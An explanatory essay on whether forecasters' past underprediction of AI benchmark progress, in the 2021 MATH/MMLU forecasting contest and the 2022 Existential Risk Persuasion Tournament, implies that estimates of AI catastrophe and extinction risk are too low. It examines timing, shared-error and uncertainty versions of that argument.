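# Past underprediction of AI progress as evidence that AI risk is underestimated

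## The argument from late forecasts to underestimated risk

For more than a decade, researchers have run surveys and contests to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date. In several well-known cases, the forecasts underpredicted progress, and an AI system passed a milestone years early or scored far above what almost anyone had thought likely. Many of the same forecasters have also estimated the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Some observers argue that if these forecasters expected too little of AI, their estimates of the danger are probably too low as well.

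A modest example comes from 2022, when AI did far better on a test of competition mathematics than professional forecasters had expected. The organiser of the forecasting contest posted the results on an online forum, and one reader replied that the post had made them feel "more doomy" about AI risk than anything else on the site that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason." The reader was disturbed that several skilled forecasters had given a tiny chance to a step in AI progress that then happened.

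A mathematics score is relevant to whether AI will kill anyone only given a further premise, which the reader was inclined to accept but did not state.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, come closer to stating the argument. They list unpredictability as a "risk amplifier", alongside competitive racing, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. They write that for over a decade, breakthroughs have come sooner than researchers predicted. Companies and governments base their plans on those forecasts, so dangerous capabilities appear before the safety measures meant to contain them. Grey and Segerie add that the record shows how hard it is to forecast the risks themselves. One of their sources, Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), ends by warning that badly underestimating near-future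 progress "could be very risky".

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Forecasts of AI capability have been too low.
2. The error was systematic: it ran the same way across many questions and many forecasters, and bad luck does not explain it.
3. The error carries over to estimates of risk.
4. So estimates of risk are too low.

Anyone can check the claims about past forecasts against what happened, but the claim that the error carries over to estimates of risk is much harder to check. People also mean different things by it. Some mean that danger will arrive sooner (the timing argument), and some that the same mistake distorts forecasts of both progress and risk (the shared-error argument). Others mean that people with a poor record should be less sure of everything, including risk (the uncertainty argument). A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

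The conclusion must also specify whose estimate of AI risk is too low, since there is no single agreed estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that answers in one survey ranged from 0% to 100%, and that the estimates of generalist forecasters and subject experts differ by roughly a factor of ten. Grey and Segerie collect public estimates from prominent people, ranging from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). A record of underprediction might be evidence that the lowest of these estimates are too low, but it can hardly show that the highest are.

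### What a capability forecast looks like

Most of the cases concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. A forecaster can therefore predict a score and later compare it with the result.

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over the possible scores. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's best score is as likely to fall above 30% as below it, and sees only a 5% chance of anything over 45%. Then 30% is the 50th percentile (the median) of the forecast and 45% is the 95th. A true score of 50% would lie beyond the 95th percentile, in a range the forecaster considered very unlikely. A true score of 35% would also mean the median was an underprediction, but the forecaster would have little reason to be surprised.

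A single result far above the forecast is weak evidence of systematic underprediction. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see one result in twenty land above their 95th percentile. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If forecasters are well calibrated, the chance that ten independent results all fall above the median is 1 in 1,024. But AI benchmarks are rarely independent. A single advance in method can raise scores on several tests in the same month, so ten misses may be equivalent to only two or three independent ones. People also remember surprises more easily than forecasts that came out about right, so a fair test of the "systematic" premise has to count both.

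Two groups of forecasters, domain experts and superforecasters, recur in this literature. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a subject, such as machine learning or biosecurity, whatever their record at prediction. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes them as people with a record of accuracy over short time horizons, but nobody has a record on forecasts that extend to the end of the century.

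### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction, usually by a given date. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity can never recover. Existential outcomes include extinction and permanent loss of control to AI systems.

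Capability forecasts can be checked soon, and the results can strongly favour one forecaster over another. If one person gave a benchmark result a 50% chance and another gave it 5%, the result's occurrence favours the first person ten to one. If two people put extinction by 2100 at 1% and 10%, they gave survival a 99% and a 90% chance, so survival would favour the first person by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who began evenly split between them would, after several decades, be only about 52% confident in the more optimistic one. If humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. We also can't check whether extinction forecasts are calibrated, because that takes many similar events and extinction can happen at most once.

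Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon may have little to do with extinction, while the most important questions may take decades to resolve. As a partial remedy, they propose asking forecasters clusters of short-run questions that serve as early-warning signs of a long-run danger. Another is "reciprocal scoring", which rewards teams of skilled forecasters for predicting each other's median answers and gives feedback within days. Reciprocal scoring is meant to ease an incentive problem that Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, where he notes that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

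Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for thinking carefully about what other careful forecasters think. If they all make the same mistake, they will still predict each other well and score highly, so the method is of little use for checking whether they all underestimate risk. Evidence on that question has to be less direct, and its source depends on which argument is being made.

### The timing argument

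The simplest version starts from the way many people build a risk estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the risk into the chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and the chance of a catastrophe afterwards. The same split works for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then

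$$P(\text{catastrophe by 2050}) = P(\text{AGI by 2050}) \times P(\text{catastrophe by 2050} \mid \text{AGI by 2050}).$$

The last term, the conditional risk, is the probability of catastrophe given that AI has reached a stated level. Someone who puts AGI by 2050 at 40% and the conditional risk at 5% has an overall risk estimate of 2%. If a run of milestones reached earlier than forecast persuades them that AGI by 2050 is 80% likely, their overall estimate doubles to 4%, even though their conditional risk is still 5%.

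A rise of this kind does not necessarily reflect an earlier mistake. In a 2023 essay written soon after GPT-4's release, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who sees a small risk conditional on something likely but uncertain can expect to become more worried as that thing happens, before becoming less worried. But a coherent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith also observes that a new AI system is a reason to worry more only for people who had not already expected a system that good that soon.

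The doubling from 2% to 4% is also an increase in risk *by 2050*, not necessarily in risk overall. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, which build up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, and step risks, which spike at a single transition. The arrival of superhuman AI is a step risk. An earlier arrival changes when people face the step, but makes it more dangerous only if it raises the conditional risk.

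An early arrival could increase the risk by leaving less time to prepare. The 2022 paper illustrates this with figures presented as guesses. It puts the risk at 50% if superhuman AI had arrived that year, falling by about one percentage point with each year of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). On those figures, arriving ten years ahead of schedule adds about ten percentage points of risk. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives further reasons to expect more risk from an early arrival. Institutions would have had less time to learn and to spend money on the problem, and AI progress after that point would probably be faster, which makes it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. It also gives a reason to expect less risk. Developers train today's systems on human writing, which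 teaches the systems a good deal about human values, and a later design might lack that advantage.

Testing the argument therefore means checking whether *dangerous* capabilities, and not only high exam scores, have arrived earlier than forecast, and whether protective work has failed to speed up with them. The argument weakens if people with low risk estimates already assumed early arrival, because their estimates then account for it. It also weakens if the main obstacle to harm lies outside the AI system, such as laboratory skill or access to materials.

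### The shared-error argument

The claim here is about forecasters' habits of thought. Suppose a forecaster answers every question about the future by assuming that big changes are rare and next year will look much like this one. That forecaster will predict a small gain on a benchmark and give extinction a very small probability. If the benchmark prediction has just turned out far too low, there is some reason to suspect that the extinction estimate is too low as well.

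Another forecaster might have underpredicted progress on the same benchmark because they had not foreseen one particular training technique. Learning about the technique will improve their next mathematics forecast, but it gives them almost no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. The two misses look identical from the outside, but whether each one bears on AI risk depends on what caused it.

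Even if the same mistake affects forecasts of both AI progress and AI risk, it does not necessarily lower the risk estimate. Someone who underrates AI will underrate what it could do in an attack, but also what it could do for defence or for research on its own safety. We cannot tell from the forecasting record which of these matters more.

The most natural test is whether the people who did worst on short-run questions about AI also gave the lowest risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, describes this as an aim of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked the same people both sorts of question so that, ideally, short-run accuracy would show whose long-run judgments to trust. A clear link between underprediction and low risk estimates would support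 the shared-error argument. The lack of one would count against it, though not decisively, because comparing forecasters cannot reveal an error that all of them made. The forecasters' written reasons are better evidence of such an error, if the same assumption underlies both their short-run forecasts and their risk estimates. Past predictions of harm that did not come true count against the argument, since they suggest that a person can underestimate progress and overestimate harm at the same time.

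### The uncertainty argument

The last version needs no shared habit, only the thought that people who were confidently wrong should be less confident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the mathematics for a different subject, the safety of particle colliders. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argue, it really gives the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *s* be the chance that the argument is sound, *r* the chance of disaster that the report gives, and *u* the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. The full probability is then

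$$s\,r + (1 - s)\,u.$$

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues raise the objection that more uncertainty could as easily decrease a probability as increase it. They reply that doubt pushes an extremely low estimate up, because almost any alternative is higher, and pushes an extremely high one down. As an invented example, suppose that after a run of bad forecasts everyone allows a 20% chance that their reasoning about AI risk is worthless, in which case they should fall back on an estimate of 10%. Someone at 0.1% should then move to about 2%, someone at 10% should stay there, and someone at 95% should drop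 to 78%. The argument is therefore strongest against very small estimates, and it does not support a general claim that risk estimates are too low.

The result in that example depends heavily on the fallback of 10%. If the fallback were 0.1%, the person at 10% should drop to about 8%. Much of the dispute over uncertainty and AI is about what this number should be. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, and that extinction is just one distant possibility among many. Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that "we have no idea" is no reason to expect safety. He considers the defence that things which kill all of humanity are very rare, and finds that it depends on the comparison one picks. None of a hundred or so major inventions has wiped out humanity, but a more intelligent species has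 emerged from an older one a dozen or so times, and he counts the older one as wiped out every time. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that if things go badly by default, unless people succeed at something difficult, then not knowing what will happen is grounds for pessimism.

Misses in both directions would be good evidence for the uncertainty argument, because they would show that forecasters' ranges are too narrow, regardless of which direction is more common. If forecasters were well calibrated on most AI questions, apart from a few very large misses, they would have less reason to widen their estimates of risk.

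## The 2021 contest on the MATH and MMLU tests

The mathematics score that unsettled the forum reader was one result in a forecasting contest. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the contest in August 2021, and his research group commissioned forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks. Two of these, MATH and MMLU, test language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text. Steinhardt had helped create both benchmarks.

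### What the tests contain

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. The AI system has to produce the final answer itself rather than pick from a list of options, and a program checks whether it is correct.

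Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave six university students 20 problems from the dataset, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best language model scored 6.9% on MATH. They estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they observed, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion, or about 10<sup>11</sup>. They concluded that large gains would require new methods. Having the model write out its working before it answered lowered the scores.

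MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam of nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. An easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options (the answer is 76). A much harder one, from the professional medicine set, describes a man whose surgeon tied off several blood vessels in his neck while removing his thyroid. Blood tests afterwards show abnormal calcium and hormone levels, and the test-taker must work out which of four vessels the surgeon damaged.

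Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that GPT-3 scored 43.9% and non-specialists hired online scored 34.5%. They estimated that experts would score about 89.8% in their own fields.

### How the contest worked

Of the other two benchmarks, one requires the AI system to identify the action in short video clips, and the other measures how accurately an image classifier labels images that have been deliberately tampered with.

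For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the highest accuracy that anyone would have published by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They entered full probability distributions on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the contest, and its *Hypermind* grant page lists a $147,180 contract for AI forecasts, dated March 2021. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, which Steinhardt worked out at about $20 per participant for each yearly question.

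The table compares the crowd's central forecasts with the results for June 2022. It also gives the results for June 2024, which the essay *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) compares with the forecasts from 2021.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 32% | 87.9% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 68% | 90.0% |
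| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 83% | 77.5% |
| Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | 81% | 73.7% |

The 2024 MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with extra software around it, so the model alone might have scored lower.

In 2022 the MATH forecast was too low by almost 38 percentage points. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU forecast missed by about 10 points, but the result was also outside the crowd's 90% range. The video and robustness results fell within their 90% ranges. If four forecasts are well calibrated and independent, two or more results will fall outside their 90% ranges only about one time in twenty. MATH and MMLU are not independent, though, so the two misses are weaker evidence of bias than they would otherwise be.

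Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters did. He was surprised at first that they predicted a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and he found it hard to believe that a system might reach 80% by 2028. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off, but researchers had not registered forecasts that could confirm this.

### The robustness result

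The robustness benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution pictures in ten categories. A program called AutoAttack searches for slight changes to each picture's pixels that make the classifier mislabel it. The usual rules let it change each pixel value by at most 8 parts in 255, or about 3% of the full range (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*). The classifier's score is the share of pictures it still labels correctly.

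Steinhardt found the slow progress here somewhat worrying because it suggested to him that AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties advanced slowly. If he was right, the timing argument is stronger, because safety work would be falling behind while capabilities arrived earlier than expected.

Later research gives some support to the idea that robustness is unusually hard to improve. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computing power improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, even with unlimited training pictures. 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time would need around 3,000 years to do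 that many. Companies that spent heavily on larger models could therefore expect better mathematics scores but not much more robustness.

Still, the claim about safety properties in general rests on one benchmark and a 3.8-point shortfall that the forecasters had considered quite possible. Debenedetti and colleagues report a record of 71% in 2023, so the score forecast for June 2022 arrived perhaps only a year or so late. By June 2024, video recognition, a capability, had also fallen short of its forecast. The results therefore split between text and images, and *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggests a possible reason: developers moved their attention to language models after 2021.

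It is also unclear how relevant this benchmark is to safety. Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack's changes are unrealistically strong, so strong that even simple programs detect nearly all the altered pictures. They also argue that results on such small pictures do not carry over to larger ones. The contest is much better evidence that forecasters missed the rise of language models than that safety research was falling behind.

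### Were the forecasters unlucky?

The contest's design might excuse the misses. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, so some of them looked more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about this when he entered his predictions. After the results came out, he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if he could have entered a wider distribution, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. He missed badly on two questions but still finished 70th out of 146, slightly better than average, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*.

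The timing of the MATH record was also unlucky. Google published the 50.3% score of its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But a day's delay would have made little difference to the longer forecasts. In 2021 the crowd had predicted 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025. Minerva far exceeded the first figure a year early and came within two points of the second three years early. The timing also doesn't explain the error on MMLU, where DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set the 67.5% record in March.

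Another excuse is that forecasters had very little data. Researchers had published MATH results for only a few models, and all the results were poor. One reader of Steinhardt's review replied that this was a reason for a wider distribution, because nobody had yet tried very hard to do well on the test. The reader pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A lack of data can excuse a low median, but the reader is right that it doesn't justify a narrow range.

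A separate forecast, made without the contest's low pay, restrictive website and awkward closing date, makes it harder to blame the contest for the underprediction. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group chosen for its good record and its interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used software that let them enter any distribution they liked. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than that.

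The forecasters seem to have missed how much new methods would help. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes several that Google combined in Minerva. Google gave an existing language model further training on technical writing and prompted it to work through each problem step by step. It also had the model produce many solutions and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3 and far fewer than 10<sup>35</sup>. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress on MATH would need new methods, but the methods arrived within about sixteen months. Having the model write out its steps, which had lowered scores in 2021, was now one of the main reasons for the gain.

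### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt urged researchers to register forecasts and published his own for June 2023, which he and his research group had spent an hour on. For MATH, they first assumed that scores would keep rising at the average rate since the test came out, 2.9 points a month, which gave 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump, so they then tried 60% of that rate and got 71%. Adding up the improvements that seemed within reach also gave about 71%. Steinhardt listed his past underestimates as a reason to go higher, and settled on a median of 73% after seeing that Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was at 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

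The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. He judged that Metaculus had done marginally better. The MATH figure excludes a further gain of about 10 points from the same research, because the method used training data that the rules did not allow. Including that gain would have put the result at roughly his 70th percentile, still well within the range he expected.

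The Hypermind forecasters improved only on MATH. They raised their median for 2023 from 21% to about 64%, and the result was inside their range. On MMLU their median was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had already said that this forecast looked too low. Minerva scored about 20 points higher than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of MMLU, so a single model with the strengths of both would have scored about 74% without any new advance. One participant later suggested that Hypermind's display of the current record had pulled less informed forecasters' predictions down towards it.

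The same participant had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before OpenAI published it. Forecasters who rely on public results are always somewhat behind the companies' own researchers, and this lag alone could make their predictions too low when progress is fast.

Steinhardt had published his reasons, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4. He attributed about 8 points of the gain to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 to its larger size, 4 to a better balance between size and training data, and 2 to more data overall, and he subtracted about 1 point because the model had seen less specialised mathematics. These figures are guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. He had anticipated most of these sources but had forgotten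 that larger models are usually trained on more data too. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger, more capable general models.

### Did the bias last?

Steinhardt acknowledged that two results on related tests are too few to show that anyone is well calibrated. They do show that forecasters could correct much of the error within a year if they followed the research closely and took their earlier misses into account. But Steinhardt thought the superforecasters in the XPT, who made their predictions the same year, still predicted scores that were too low on both tests.

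Longer-range forecasts improved too. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for June 2024 were 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU, about 5 and 2 points below the 2024 results in the table. The Hypermind crowd's forecasts for the same date, made a year earlier, were 56 and 22 points too low.

Part of that improvement was inevitable, however, because a forecast of 83% can be too low by at most 17 points, while a forecast of 32% can be too low by as much as 68. Before making the later predictions, forecasters had also seen language models make their largest jump on these tests, an advantage they will not have when a new kind of test appears. Leading models have now effectively solved both MATH and MMLU, so any remaining tendency to underpredict can only show up on harder problems.

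## The 2022 tournament that asked about both AI progress and extinction

In the XPT, superforecasters made the MATH and MMLU predictions that looked too low to Steinhardt, and they also estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity. Because the same 169 people answered both kinds of question, the tournament is an unusually direct test of the shared-error argument.

### Who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but her table of AI risk estimates includes 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, and only about 30 of them gave estimates as AI specialists.

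Neither group was a random sample. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results quotes a figure from the full report that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Another reader puts the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

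Other kinds of selection may instead have narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks. He also thought some of the most worried experts might have stayed away to spend their time reducing the risks.

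### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and revised their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of argument and revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could change its own. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

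Everyone had to estimate the existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and some people chose to answer all 45. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions in the tournament. The institute counted 172 when it later scored the forecasts, probably because many questions had several dates.

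The institute paid for persuasion as well as accuracy, with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

The debate changed few minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed by about half in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion, since news about AI safety during those months could also have reassured the experts.

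### What they expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual results on three language benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

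| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three rows probably give the probability of a score at least as high as the real one, because a benchmark score can take so many values that any exact one is unlikely. On that reading, the MATH result fell at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 79th percentile of the experts'. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY puts the true score only a little above their median. The olympiad figures are the probabilities that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

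None of the experts' four figures is surprising alone, because events with a 20% or 25% chance are common, but all four are below 50%. Over many questions, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated group would have about a 1 in 25 chance of averaging as low as the experts did and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters did.

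But the questions are far from independent. If they were so closely correlated that they amounted to a single question, the chances would be about 1 in 4 for the experts and 1 in 10 for the superforecasters. The actual correlation is somewhere between none and complete, so the evidence of bias is fairly good for the superforecasters and much weaker for the experts.

The superforecasters also had less excuse than the Hypermind forecasters of 2021, because Minerva had set its record on MATH four months before the tournament closed. They still gave the further progress that followed less than a 10% chance.

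Both groups may also have underestimated spending on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. Karger said in September 2024 that he expected both figures to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off.

### What they expected of climate technology

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology when they forecast the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year.

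| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of green hydrogen, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters' forecast for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. These errors make it hard to attribute the AI misses to a general habit of expecting little change, because someone with that habit would have correctly predicted expensive hydrogen and hardly any carbon capture.

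The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, and not only because the experts understood AI better.

The climate errors fit the uncertainty argument better than the shared-error argument, though the medians alone cannot show whether the results fell outside the forecasters' ranges.

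### Why nobody stood out overall

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts were more accurate on AI benchmarks, but that advantage was too small a part of the total to put them ahead.

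Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

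The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, such as attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. A no-change rule would have failed on the AI benchmarks. Someone who used it for MATH at the end of the tournament would have predicted a score of about 50%, but AI systems have since effectively solved that test. An overall accuracy score therefore rewards people mainly for expecting little change, even though that approach worked poorly for AI.

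### What they thought of the danger

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. Hadshar gives the final medians, and the experts' figures come only from the AI specialists.

| AI risk estimate | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
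| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and the AI experts' estimate was 200 times as high. For extinction by 2100, the experts' estimate was about eight times as high. Even the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction this century, although they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe.

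People who use these estimates have reason to care which group to believe. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe to judge whether faster science is worth its dangers. He called the forecasts the "gold standard" but stressed that they might be wrong. According to Karger, many of Clancy's results depend on which group's figures he uses.

The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. It then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list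 in a later survey, several people chose the lowest number still on it.

An institute employee, replying to comments on the announcement, thought the effect would probably be smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group. If the experiment did change their answers, their median risk estimates would partly reflect how people handle small numbers and not only what they believe about AI.

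### Did the more accurate forecasters see more danger?

The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their long-run risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

This is evidence against the shared-error argument, but the comparison would quite likely miss a link between underestimating AI progress and giving low risk estimates even if one existed.

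One problem is that the accuracy score combines AI with climate, weapons and everything else. Suppose that people's risk estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with their accuracy on the four AI questions in the table, and none at all with their accuracy on the other 34. If every question counted equally and people's scores on different questions were independent, the correlation with overall accuracy would be only

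$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{38}} \approx 0.16.$$

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a strong link on AI would have been barely detectable in the combined score. The climate questions could have made it even harder to detect, because a participant who expected all technology to advance quickly would have been more accurate on MATH but less accurate on carbon capture.

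Looking only at the AI questions would remove that problem but leave very little to measure, because the four outcomes mostly reflect one development, the rapid improvement of language models. Someone would look like a good or poor forecaster on all four questions depending on a single guess about whether that improvement would continue.

Participants may also have differed too little in accuracy for a correlation with their risk estimates to show. If all 169 had underrated AI by the same amount, and each had therefore put the risk at a third of what it should have been, accuracy would have no correlation with risk estimates. Yet every estimate would be too low, for the reason the shared-error argument gives. The participants did differ, but both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI outcomes, so they shared much of the error.

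Accuracy is also not quite the right measure, because people who expected far too much AI progress and people who expected far too little would both score badly. Under the shared-error argument, only the second group's risk estimates should be too low. A better test would be whether people who forecast less AI progress also gave lower risk estimates, regardless of how much progress actually occurred.

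Karger described a comparison of this kind in 2024, before most of the answers were known. The researchers took the thirds of participants with the highest and lowest AI risk estimates and looked for short-run questions on which the two groups' median forecasts differed greatly. They found hardly any. Karger therefore expected the later accuracy results to be "muddy", and called it "completely wishful thinking" to think two years of answers would show who was right about the long run.

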